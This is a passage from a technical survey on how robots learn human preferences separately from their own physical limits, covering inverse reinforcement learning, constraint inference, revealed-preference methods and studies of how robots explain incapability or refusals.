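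The model leaves out deadlines and probable errors, which are hard to express as a reward term. It also covers only what people want to do themselves, not what they want the robot to do. Someone who wants the robot to avoid the glasses, but doesn't want to unload them themselves, has no way to express this.

A later paper, *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026), lets the learner and the expert have any two reward functions. For example, a car and a pedestrian at a junction have different destinations, and the car has to yield while still heading for its own. The learner's behaviour changes what the expert does, so the learning has to happen while the two interact.

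### Planning with limits and preferences together

The tidying robot of Li and colleagues handles physical constraints and personal preferences through separate kinds of feedback. Their method, In-Context Learning from Human Feedback (ICLHF), uses a language model that learns from text in its prompt, without retraining. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the task, the state of the objects and the preferences recorded so far. It produces a plan and a rough goal, such as which objects should be on or near others.
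2. An optimisation program calculates exact positions and checks for collisions and unstable piles.
3. A motion planner works out how the arm should move.
4. If something fails, a description of the failure goes back to the language model, which repairs the plan. If the person gives an instruction or rearranges things, the model adds a preference to its record and uses it in later tasks too.

When a physical failure forces a change of plan, the model also receives the relationships between objects that caused the failure, so that the new plan can still suit the person. If the arm failed to reach the top shelf, the plate would go elsewhere, but the record of where the person likes plates could stay the same. When the record grows too long, the model condenses it into more general preferences.

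In simulated table-tidying with 5 to 10 everyday objects, the model's description of the person's preference had a similarity of 0.86 to the true one, compared with 0.39 when the prompt lacked the material on learning preferences. A score for the feasibility of its plans rose from 10.7 to 26.5. When a language model chose exact positions itself for only 3 to 5 objects on a dining table, it found a collision-free arrangement 57% of the time, while the optimisation program always succeeded. This is a reason to calculate physical limits instead of leaving them to the language model.

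In simulated household tasks, plans that considered only physical constraints missed the person's preferences, and plans that considered only preferences were often impractical. A real Franka arm also tidied a table using the full method, but the researchers report only examples of this. The language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are dated.

According to the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), the APRICOT system asks users about ambiguous preferences and adapts its plans to geometric limits.

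*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of language models, separates constraints that come from the world from those that come from the user. It gave ten models 307 household tasks to plan in text. When the task is to remove wrinkles from a suit, for example, there may be no iron at home, and the user may worry about tools that get very hot. The test reveals a constraint only when the model's plan breaks it, and the model then has to plan again. GPT-5 did best, producing a good plan that met every constraint in 67.75% of tasks.

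On average, the models broke known user constraints 0.50 times per task and world constraints 0.30 times. But GPT-5 broke both kinds about equally often, 0.20 times per task, so the difference may reflect weaker models more than a lasting difficulty with preferences. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Asking, learning or handing over

The robot should ask about a second choice if knowing the answer would improve the expected result by more than the effort of answering. Suppose the person is equally likely to value the lower shelf at 8 and the counter at 3, or the reverse. Guessing has an expected value of 5.5. Asking gives 8, so it is worthwhile if answering takes the person less than 2.5 points of effort. The robot could also hand over the plate, which is worth the full 10 minus the person's effort in putting it away.

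*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL, a planner that makes this decision for a whole sequence of tasks. COIL can use a skill the robot already has, ask how the person wants something done, ask for a lesson, or hand the task to the person. In most of the experiments, each robot action has a cost of 10, a question 20, and a task done by the person 80. A lesson has a cost of 50, 100 or 200, depending on how hard the person finds teaching. Dropping an object or putting it in the wrong place adds 100.

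With these costs, the best decision depends on how often an object will turn up. Suppose a lesson costs 100 and the robot doesn't know where mugs go. For one mug, learning costs 100 + 20 + 10 = 130 and handing it over costs 80, so the robot should hand it over. For two mugs, learning costs 140 and handing them over costs 160, so the robot should learn. If a lesson costs 200, the robot should learn only if at least four mugs will turn up.

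Vats and colleagues treat this as a facility location problem, in which a company chooses which warehouses to open so that it can serve all its customers cheaply. Tasks are the customers. A lesson is like a warehouse that is expensive to open but can serve every similar task that follows, while a request for human help serves only one task. A fast approximate algorithm finds a good plan. To decide whether to ask about a preference, their system, COIL, works out the plan it would follow after each possible answer. It asks if the expected reduction in the plan's total burden is greater than the burden of the question, so it doesn't usually ask about objects it will hand over anyway.

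COIL also estimates the probability that a lesson will succeed and updates it after each attempt. In a simulated packing task with 30 objects, the mugs were too wide for the gripper, so no lesson could help. The table shows the average total cost, including that of a version of COIL that always assumed lessons would work.

| Price of a lesson | COIL | COIL without adaptation | Best rival method |
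|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,519 | 1,630 | 1,705 |
| 100 | 1,722 | 1,940 | 1,990 |
| 200 | 2,099 | 2,495 | 2,528 |

At the highest penalty, the best competing method handed over every object but still asked about the person's preferences. COIL learned the gripper's limit through failed lessons, which a designer could avoid by giving the planner the widths of the gripper and the mugs.

The researchers also ran five sequences of 20 objects on a real conveyor belt, with the cost of a person's help set at 50 and a pre-trained program teaching the robot. In four of them, COIL's average cost was 870, compared with 1,075 for a rival planner that asked about preferences whenever it was unsure. In the fifth, the robot failed to learn to handle a white mug, possibly because its shiny surface interfered with the cameras. COIL then left 19 of the 20 objects to the person, which suggests that it can give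 up too easily after one failure. COIL also needs to know the list of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences don't change.

COIL would not choose the lower shelf as a compromise. It gives the same penalty of 100 to every place other than the preferred one, so the total penalty is 110 for leaving a plate in any wrong place and 80 for handing it over. To choose a second-best shelf, it would need a reward function that scores each place separately.

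COIL relies on a designer's function to predict whether a skill will work on a new object. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, judge this from the robot's predicted behaviour. Their system samples several motions from a trained robot controller, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each description matches the person's instruction, and also assigns a probability to "none of the above".

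The model is often overconfident, so the researchers calibrate it on labelled examples. They use the probabilities it gave to correct answers to set a threshold, and the system keeps every option above it. The threshold is low enough for the set to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, as long as new tasks resemble the examples. The robot then acts on what is left:

- If one motion remains, the robot carries it out.
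- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant, for example "on the left or the right?"
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to step in and correct its movements, and learns from the correction.

In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones that didn't calibrate the model. It can tell an unclear wish from a missing ability, but it responds to a missing ability with more training. Training could teach an arm to insert a block more precisely, but it couldn't help the short arm reach the back of the top shelf. The system also has no option to hand the plate over for good or put it on the lower shelf instead.

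## Can limits and preferences be told apart from behaviour?

Before a robot can compromise, ask a question or hand a task over, it has to know which parts of a demonstration came from its own limits. It often can't tell this from the demonstration. For example, someone whose call starts in 30 seconds and someone who hates waiting may send the same robot to their desk at the same speed.

### Why a deadline looks like impatience

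Write r(ξ) for the reward of a trip apart from the time it takes, T(ξ) for its duration and D for the deadline. The person with the call wants the trip that solves

maximise r(ξ), subject to T(ξ) ≤ D

The impatient person has no deadline and wants the trip that solves

maximise r(ξ) − λ · T(ξ)

where λ is the number of points that each second of waiting costs them. Suppose their best trip, ξ*, happens to take exactly D seconds. Then every other trip ξ satisfies

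r(ξ) − λ · T(ξ) ≤ r(ξ*) − λ · D

If ξ also meets the deadline, T(ξ) is at most D, so r(ξ) can't be higher than r(ξ*). The impatient person's trip is therefore also the best one for the person with the call.

The reverse holds if extra time brings diminishing returns. Let R(D) be the best reward that a trip of at most D seconds can earn. With diminishing returns, R rises more and more slowly as D grows, so if we set λ to the slope of R at D, the D-second trip is the impatient person's favourite too. This λ is called the deadline's Lagrange multiplier, and it measures what one more second would be worth.

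Suppose the wheeled robot carries coffee 12 metres to a desk, and a trip of T seconds scores −900/T because faster trips spill more. The person with a call in 30 seconds uses all of that time, to spill as little as possible. Someone with no deadline who loses one point per second of waiting also chooses 30 seconds, because the slope of −900/T there is 900/30² = 1. For that person, a 25-second trip scores −36 − 25 = −61, a 30-second trip −60 and a 36-second trip −61.

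The two people start to behave differently when something changes. The new robot in the table spills a quarter as much as the old one and has twice its top speed.

| Situation | Person with a deadline | Impatient person (λ = 1) | λ that would imitate the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old robot, call in 30 s | 30 s | 30 s | 1 |
| Old robot, call in 60 s | 60 s | 30 s | 0.25 |
| New robot, call in 30 s | 30 s | 15 s | 0.25 |

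If a designer mistakes the deadline for impatience and moves the learned reward to the new robot, the robot will deliver the coffee in 15 seconds and spill twice as much as necessary. An impatient person's λ is the same on every robot, but the λ for a deadline depends on both the deadline and the robot.

### Where behaviour gives the deadline away

If the robot finishes before a deadline, that deadline's λ is zero. This is one of the standard optimality conditions for constrained problems, which *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses to infer constraints. If the call is 40 seconds away and the person still asks for a 30-second trip, the deadline can't be the reason.

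The condition about diminishing returns can also fail. Suppose there are only three routes, lasting 10, 20 and 30 seconds and worth 0, 4 and 10 points. Someone with 20 seconds to spare takes the 20-second route. An impatient person never does, because they would prefer it to the 10-second route only if λ were below 0.4, and to the 30-second route only if λ were above 0.6. So anyone who takes the 20-second route is not trading points for seconds at a fixed rate.

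Mistakes can also help distinguish a limit from a preference. Suppose an impatient person chooses among coffee trips of 24, 30 and 36 seconds by the noisy-choice formula with β = 1. They pick 36 seconds 23% of the time, so they have a 93% chance of picking it at least once in ten trips. A person with a 30-second deadline never picks it. But a more consistent impatient person, with β = 5, picks 30 seconds 99% of the time and looks just as punctual. To infer a deadline from ten punctual trips, the robot has to know how consistent the person is, and it can judge that only from their behaviour.

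### The argument that behaviour is never enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this difficulty into a general argument. It runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into actions, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness.
2. Grant the robot perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every state. Watching for longer then adds nothing.
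3. Every reward fits this behaviour, given a suitable planner. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces what the person does.
4. The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the reward and planner that the shortest computer program can describe. But no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces it. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as they do regardless. In another, they get a point for each thing they happen to do, and greedily collect the points.
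5. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek the worst instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite.
6. A reasonable pair needs a longer program than the absurd ones, because it has to record how each human bias works. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

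They conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation. Without these assumptions, whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 3 to 5 for any reasonable programming language, though they admit that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means here. They label step 6 a conjecture and support it with evidence about bias and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even if we reject step 6, simplicity can't identify the true reward, because the reversed reward in step 5 remains possible.

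Researchers who use the noisy-choice formula make an easily overlooked normative assumption when they require β to be at least zero. In the example of the slow arm passing a seated person, someone who likes slow motion (reward 0.25T) and chooses with β = 1 behaves the same way as someone who hates slow motion (reward −0.25T) and chooses with β = −1, favouring what they like least. The requirement excludes the second person. Hardly anyone would object to it, but demonstrations cannot justify it because both people behave identically.

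### What measuring the robot settles

A designer might reply that a robot is easier to understand than a person because a robot's limits, unlike a person's forgetfulness, can be looked up or measured.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument. In step 2, the robot already has a perfect model of the environment, which includes the arm's limits when a person is steering an arm. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the robot knows those limits, and they still find the person's wishes undetermined. Measuring the limits shows only how much of the behaviour they can explain.

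When the coffee robot's battery lasts only 30 seconds, a 30-second trip can't show whether the person is also in a hurry. With twice the charge, the same trip never reaches the battery's limit, so that limit's λ is zero and the hurry must come from the person or from how they use the controls. The meter can't show whether the person has a call or hates waiting, but the robot can ask them.

Measurement also doesn't capture limits in how a person uses the robot, such as an awkward joystick or a mistaken belief about what the arm can do. A designer has to estimate those from behaviour, using assumptions about people.

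### Known limits that vary

When the limits are known and change from one choice to the next, choices can reveal a good deal about preferences. Economists have studied this case with shoppers who have known budgets and face varying prices. They ask whether a single utility function, their term for a reward function, could explain everything a shopper bought. Afriat's theorem answers this for any finite list of purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the theorem as a method of IRL.

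Energy can take the place of money for a robot. Suppose an owner decides how many rooms a cleaning robot should vacuum and how many it should mop on one charge, first with one robot and then with another.

| Robot | Battery used to vacuum a room | Battery used to mop a room | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | Vacuum 6, mop 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | Vacuum 2, mop 6 |

Write p_k for the two energy costs on robot k and x_k for the numbers of rooms the owner chose. The budget is p_k · x ≤ 1, meaning that the costs times the rooms must not exceed one full battery. According to the theorem, some utility that always rises with more clean rooms explains all the choices exactly when there are numbers u_k and λ_k, with every λ_k above zero, such that

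u_s ≤ u_k + λ_k · p_k · (x_s − x_k) for every pair of choices k and s

Here u_k is the utility of choice k, and λ_k is the Lagrange multiplier for that robot's battery, meaning the value of a little more charge. The theorem therefore gives each robot its own λ but keeps one utility for the owner, which separates the robots' limits from the owner's preferences, as the coffee example required.

A computer can look for these numbers with a linear program. In the cleaning example, each choice would have used 140% of the other robot's battery, so u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities. The theorem also builds a utility from them:

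U(x) = the smallest, over all k, of u_k + λ_k · p_k · (x − x_k)

On a third robot that uses 10% per room for either job, this utility is highest for five rooms vacuumed and five mopped. But u₂ = 0.2 also satisfies the inequalities, and the utility built from it is highest for four rooms vacuumed and six mopped. A whole set of utilities fits the data, and Krishnamurthy recommends keeping the set instead of picking one utility from it.

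The data can also rule out every utility that rises with more clean rooms. Suppose the owner had vacuumed two rooms and mopped four with robot 1, and done the reverse with robot 2. If the other choice would have used only 80% of the battery on each robot, the owner would have chosen each option over the other, which no such utility allows. In economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such loops of preference, whatever their length. A single choice can never violate it, so choices can fail the test only when the budgets differ.

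A robot's limits, such as those on torque, are often curved, and Krishnamurthy also covers nonlinear budgets. If g_k(x) ≤ 0 is the k-th limit and the person's choice reaches it exactly, the inequality becomes u_s ≤ u_k + λ_k · g_k(x_s). If option s was within limit k, the last term is zero or negative, so option s can't be worth more than what the person chose under that limit.

The requirement that more is always better is a normative assumption. It rules out the person who wants nothing and the person who wants the opposite. It suits energy and time, which people can use for things they value, but not a joint's range of movement, since nobody wants as much elbow rotation as possible. Real choices are also noisy, and one mistake can create a loop. Krishnamurthy's statistical tests allow for noise, but their main application is to radar rather than household robots. They use a radar's responses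 to a drone to infer whether the radar is maximising something, and what.

### Unknown limits and a known reward

A designer may have recordings from a robot whose data sheet is missing, or from a workplace with unwritten rules. If the reward is known, constraint inference can recover conditions like these. Scobee and Sastry, whose indicator removes impossible trajectories from the noisy-choice sum, use the same formula in reverse:

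1. Start with a model that lacks the unknown constraints, and compute how probable each trajectory is under the known reward.
2. List candidate constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature. Drop any candidate that a demonstration violates.
3. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of all the trajectories it would rule out. Adopt the candidate with the highest total.
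4. Update the model and repeat. Stop when another constraint would bring the predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations.

The third step works because ruling out likely trajectories that nobody demonstrated makes the denominator smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The final step prevents overfitting, since the best-fitting constraint would forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Picking one constraint at a time is quick but not always optimal, though Scobee and Sastry prove that it always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

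In a simulated 9 × 9 grid, the method used 100 demonstrations to find a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and hardly anyone would have moved that way even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a loose stopping rule, many of the constraints it found were false.

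They also tested the method on other researchers' recordings of 16 volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal both across a clear floor and round an obstacle. They inferred the reward from the clear-floor recordings. The method then detected the obstacle in the middle of the room, along with three constraints that weren't there. This small 2019 experiment shows a way round the ambiguity. The task and the walkers' aims stayed the same while the constraint changed, so the researchers could attribute the change in behaviour to the constraint.

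The result depends heavily on the reward the designer supplies. The three motions for the slow arm are A (quick and close), B (slow and wide) and C (quick and wide). The person demonstrates B, and the designer doesn't know that the arm is too slow for C.

| Assumed reward | P(B) with no constraint | P(B) if A is impossible | P(B) if C is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: dislikes waiting, values clearance | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
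| 2: likes slow motion | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Under reward 1, the method correctly infers that C is impossible. Under reward 2, C is no better than A, so the method has less need to infer a constraint. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is hard to say whether a demonstration obeys a constraint, maximises a reward or does both, and they assume a known reward for simplicity. Their method learns limits that hold on average, such as using no more than three units of energy per trip, so a single demonstration over the limit doesn't rule the constraint out, as it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

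Newer work still assumes the reward is known but needs less knowledge of the robot. Zhang and colleagues train a model of the dynamics on the demonstrations alone and use it to generate nearby motions that would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator did not choose these motions, the method treats them as evidence of a constraint. In simulated robot control tasks, it learned safer behaviour from less data than existing methods that also use fixed recordings. The slow arm's C is such a motion, and the arm's data sheet would then show whether the constraint comes from the arm or the person.

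### Learning the reward and the constraint together

Usually neither the reward nor the constraints are known. Every method for this case has to add an assumption to separate the reward's effect on behaviour from the constraints' effect.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, assume that the designer can list the features that define the task. Their method, Transferable Constraint Learning (TCL), works as follows:

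1. Ordinary IRL learns one overall reward from the demonstrations.
2. The method looks for the task reward, built only from the listed features, whose behaviour comes closest to that of the overall reward.
3. It subtracts the task reward from the overall reward. The remainder, or residual, serves as the constraint.
4. For a new task, the designer writes a new task reward. The robot maximises it while keeping the residual penalty at or below the highest value that occurs in the demonstrations.

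The researchers tested TCL in simulation, with 32 demonstrations for each of three tasks, which were carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15°, following a wall at a set distance, and wiping a surface with enough force. On 6,000 new tray-carrying problems with three kinds of object, TCL succeeded up to 89.1% of the time and beat the next best method by as much as 72%. The rival methods learned constraints that still contained parts of the original task, such as the goal's location, whereas TCL's residual had almost no correlation with the true task reward. A real Franka arm also learned to carry a bar-shaped object upright and then carried a T-shaped one, though the researchers show this only through examples. Programs produced the demonstrations, so the results don't cover the varied habits of real people.

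TCL separates the task from everything else, but not the person's preferences from the robot's limits. For the tray, the listed features were the positions of the tray and the goal. A person's preference for moving a cup slowly would end up in the residual, along with the arm's speed limit. A designer who wants to replace the arm would still have to separate the two.

Shah and colleagues use differences between people. In Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, the method MOCI assumes that all the demonstrators face the same hard constraints but fall into a few groups with different reward weights. Nobody tells it who belongs to which group. It starts from a guess and repeats these steps:

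1. For each demonstration, estimate the probability that it came from each group.
2. Adjust each group's weights to fit the demonstrations that probably belong to it, and update the estimated size of each group.
3. Among the states that nobody visited, find the one whose removal would make all the demonstrations most probable. Add it to the constraints if the gain exceeds a threshold, and look for another.

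The test used a small simulated grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten demonstrations came from a simulated walker who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker had any reason to visit. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error on the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of maximum-likelihood constraint inference and 0.36 for a neural-network method.

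Most of that lead does not come from modelling different preferences. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with a single group for everybody, its error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, against 0.0233 with two groups, and this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. MOCI also gave water a negative weight in both groups' rewards, so it counted the avoidance of water twice, as a sign that the walkers couldn't enter water and as a sign that they disliked it. The designer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

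MOCI's assumption is attractive for robots because everyone who uses a slow arm has the same speed limit. But people who use the same arm also share preferences, such as not wanting coffee spilled on a keyboard, and MOCI could classify these as constraints too. Demonstrations from one person on several arms would instead hold the preferences fixed and vary the limits.

Limits can also be learned without knowing the rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, consider limits on averages, such as average energy per trip. If two ways of behaving each respect such limits, any mixture of them does too. Their method, CoCoRL, describes each demonstration by its feature totals and treats every mixture of the demonstrations as safe. It then finds the best behaviour for a new reward inside that region. They prove that no larger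 region can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. In a driving simulation, the method learned to drive safely and carried its constraints over to new tasks. However, it counts anything outside the region as unsafe, including the quick wide pass that a new, faster arm could make.

### Would ordinary IRL do?

Inferring constraints takes a lot of computation. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), an outer loop chooses a constraint, and an inner loop then solves a whole constrained learning problem. That inner problem also has two levels, one searching for behaviour and the other for the multiplier λ that enforces the constraint.

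Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the multiplier λ is unnecessary. It affects the robot only through the product λ · c, where c is the constraint's cost, so a method that can learn any positive multiple of a cost can learn the product directly. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with a known task reward and a learned correction. They prove that the original and simplified problems have the same value when the set of possible costs is closed under positive scaling, as it is for a neural network with a suitable output layer.

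They tested this on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), including a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints limited how far the robot could go in one direction. They compared their method with MECL, a standard method that uses a multiplier, on the reward earned before the first violation and the share of attempts with a violation.

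Plain IRL had fewer violations than MECL on most measures and earned similar or somewhat more reward. With three practical changes, it earned significantly more reward than MECL on every summary measure and had significantly fewer violations on all but one. The most useful change was a penalty that keeps the learned cost small wherever the demonstrator went. Earlier IRL methods had failed when some demonstrations broke the constraint. The improved version still worked when 80% of demonstrations broke it, though it earned significantly more reward than MECL only when 20% did.

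This is good evidence that the multiplier adds little during training, but weaker evidence that IRL is the better method. As Hugessen and colleagues point out, the two methods also used different learning algorithms, and the results varied a lot between runs. Their method still requires a known task reward, so it doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward IRL can return permits unsafe behaviour. The three routes lasting 10, 20 and 30 seconds show why. Suppose the battery allows an average of at most 20 seconds per trip. The best plan takes the 10-second and 30-second routes equally often, which earns 5 points on average, against 4 for the middle route. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal has to score the two routes equally. Under that reward, taking the 30-second route every time is also optimal, and it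 drains the battery.

They also prove that two tasks with the same constraint may have no single penalty that works for both. Something similar happens with the coffee if a second person has the same call but minds spills four times as much. Imitating the second person's deadline takes a λ of 4. With the first person's λ of 1, the second person's coffee would arrive after 60 seconds. A huge penalty on every trip over 30 seconds would work for both people, but it would effectively be a hard constraint. For limits on averages, even such a penalty may not exist.

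Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare correcting the reward with inferring a constraint. Correcting the reward takes fewer samples, but the corrected reward may no longer keep the robot safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint reduces this problem, and their experiments agree with the theory. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats explicit safety constraints as essential for transferring learned rewards efficiently to new tasks.

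Hugessen and colleagues address this with a learned correction that matches the constraint's cost except for its scale. A designer can therefore remove the correction from the reward, use it as a constraint in the new task and compute a new λ. This would fix the coffee robot's λ, which became wrong when the hardware changed. The designer also needs a threshold. Taking it from the demonstrations, as Jang and colleagues do, would set it at 30 seconds on the new robot. That is right if the person had a call to make, but someone who was merely impatient would have wanted the coffee in 15 seconds.

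## Do separate limits make the robot easier to understand?

A designer who writes a 30-second deadline as a constraint, instead of as a penalty on waiting, gets a robot that behaves correctly in more situations. People might also find that robot easier to understand. The case for thinking so has three premises:

1. A separate constraint is shorter to state than a reward that has absorbed it.
2. It lets the robot say "I cannot do that" where a merged model would imply "you did not want it".
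3. Once the limits are out of the reward, the remaining weights describe only the person.

### Is a separate constraint shorter?

A simple limit is easier to understand than a penalty. "Duration ≤ 30 s" means the same on any robot. In the coffee example, the penalty that imitated this deadline was 1 point per second on the old robot and 0.25 on the new one, so people can't interpret the number unless they know which robot it came from.

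Constraints have a bigger advantage when the order of events matters. Suppose a robot must keep away from a blue area until it has visited a green one. A reward that scores only the robot's position can't express this rule, because the same position near the blue area is forbidden before the visit and allowed after it. The designer would first have to record the visit in the state.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, learn conditions like this one from demonstrations and write them in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They assume that the task reward is known. Their method alternates between two programs:

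1. A genetic algorithm starts with small formulas that compare one or two measurements with thresholds, and improves them by swapping and changing their parts. A formula's score is the share of the robot's own earlier attempts that it rules out, or zero if it rules out any demonstration. Long formulas lose points, so the search favours short ones.
2. Reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under the best formula. The new attempts join the pool that the next formula has to rule out.

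After several rounds, the method returns the formula whose behaviour is closest to the demonstrator's. In one simulated task, the true condition was to stay more than 0.2 from red at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue until coming within 0.08 of green. From 20 demonstrations, the method recovered this condition with thresholds of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081.

The table gives an example formula from each of four simulated tasks. To judge the formulas separately from the robot's skill at following them, the researchers took 1,000 trajectories that obeyed the recovered formula and counted how many broke the true condition.

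| Task | True condition | Broke the true condition | Reward (demonstrator = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Avoid red; avoid blue until green | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and nowhere else | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg touching the hole and the gripper while inserting it | 11.2% | 0.95 |

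The robot did worse when it also had to follow the formulas in new settings. In the peg task, 63.3% of its attempts broke the true condition, though the average violation was small. A slip at a single time step counts as a violation, and the learning algorithm allows some violations in return for reward. All but one of the rival methods broke the conditions in more than 85.9% of attempts in new settings, and the exception often got stuck at the start. A real Franka arm also used the learned peg formula to fill holes tilted at angles not seen in training.

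Cho and colleagues didn't test whether people can read the formulas. The formula for the second navigation task amounts to "(eventually near blue, until near green), until near red", and a reader has to work through two nested "untils" to find that the order is red, green, blue. The formula also requires nothing of a robot that starts in the red area, because starting there satisfies the outer "until" immediately. The true condition would still require that robot to go to green and then blue.

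A separate constraint is easy to state only if the designer or the learning method puts it in a short form. Many constraint inference methods store the constraint in a neural network, which is no easier to read than a reward stored the same way. Some physical limits are also long to write out, such as a payload limit that changes with the arm's posture. Cho and colleagues' four formulas all describe how to do a task, not what the robot cannot do.

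### Can the robot explain what it cannot do?

A robot that keeps its speed limit separate from its reward can explain that it moves slowly because of its joints, whereas a robot that merges the two can only say that the person likes slow motion. No published study appears to have compared how well people understand the two kinds of robot. Existing studies cover robots that show or explain an inability, and people who try to infer a robot's reward. A direct comparison could show two groups the same slow arm, tell one group about the speed limit and the other about the merged reward, and ask both how a faster arm should move.

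Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, used movement to explain. When a simulated robot cannot lift a heavy cup, their method chooses the arm motion that solves

minimise (difference between the movement of the rest of the arm and what the hand would have done) + (jerkiness), with the hand fixed where it got stuck and no collisions

The robot keeps its hand on the cup while its elbow rises, as if it were straining to lift it. Calculating this motion requires the goal and the limit as separate inputs. If the model combined the limit with the goal, leaving the cup on the table would look like the goal, and the robot would not try to lift it.

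The main experiment had 120 online participants, who each watched a video of one of five failed tasks. Half saw the new motion, and half saw the robot repeat the failing action. Among those who saw the new motion, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. Participants also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the average rank of the right one improved from 3.02 to 1.98. The wrong causes were a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. Their ratings fell on average, but the paper doesn't report them separately, so we can't tell from these early results whether people got better at distinguishing "cannot" from "may not".

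People also can't tell from the motion whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, as Kwon and colleagues point out. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to buy a stronger robot. The method covers only tasks in which the hand gets stuck, so it couldn't explain a failure to see an object or to grip it.

A robot may be both unable and forbidden to do what someone asks. *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to break into a colleague's laptop and asks a robot to fetch the backpack it is in. If the robot answers only that its arms are too weak, it implies that a stronger robot would help, while answering only that stealing is wrong implies that it could carry the bag.

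In their experiment, 97 people watched videos of a small humanoid robot refusing to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee, and the robot's chance of failure also varied. After each of three requests, participants chose the refusal they preferred.

| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
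| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

These choices didn't depend on how wrong or how difficult the request was. Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots represent moral and physical constraints separately, always mention the moral reason and mention the physical one selectively. Of these studies, this one supports separation most directly, but it tested which answers people like, not what they understand. The researchers had also told participants in advance what the robot could do, so the physical reason gave them little new information. Every request was wrong to some degree, so the experiment didn't cover refusals based only on a physical limit, such as when the arm is too slow. One participant who wanted both reasons said it is useful to know that the robot throws badly, because someone might later ask it to throw something away.

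Other studies also measure attitudes more often than understanding. In the online study behind *REX* (2024), robots that repaired a failure and explained it gained more trust and satisfaction. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), which studied AI systems other than robots, found that people viewed refusals less negatively when the system explained them. But *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that a robot's explanations may fail to improve people's understanding or decisions. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence on understanding. In its online study, telling people technical concepts about a robot improved their mental model of it.

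### What people infer by watching

People can also infer a robot's reward from its behaviour, using the same kind of inference that a robot makes about them. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each step. If the robot takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid the mud, an observer can tell that the penalty for mud is greater than the penalty for two steps. If the detour would take four extra steps, the robot crosses the mud.

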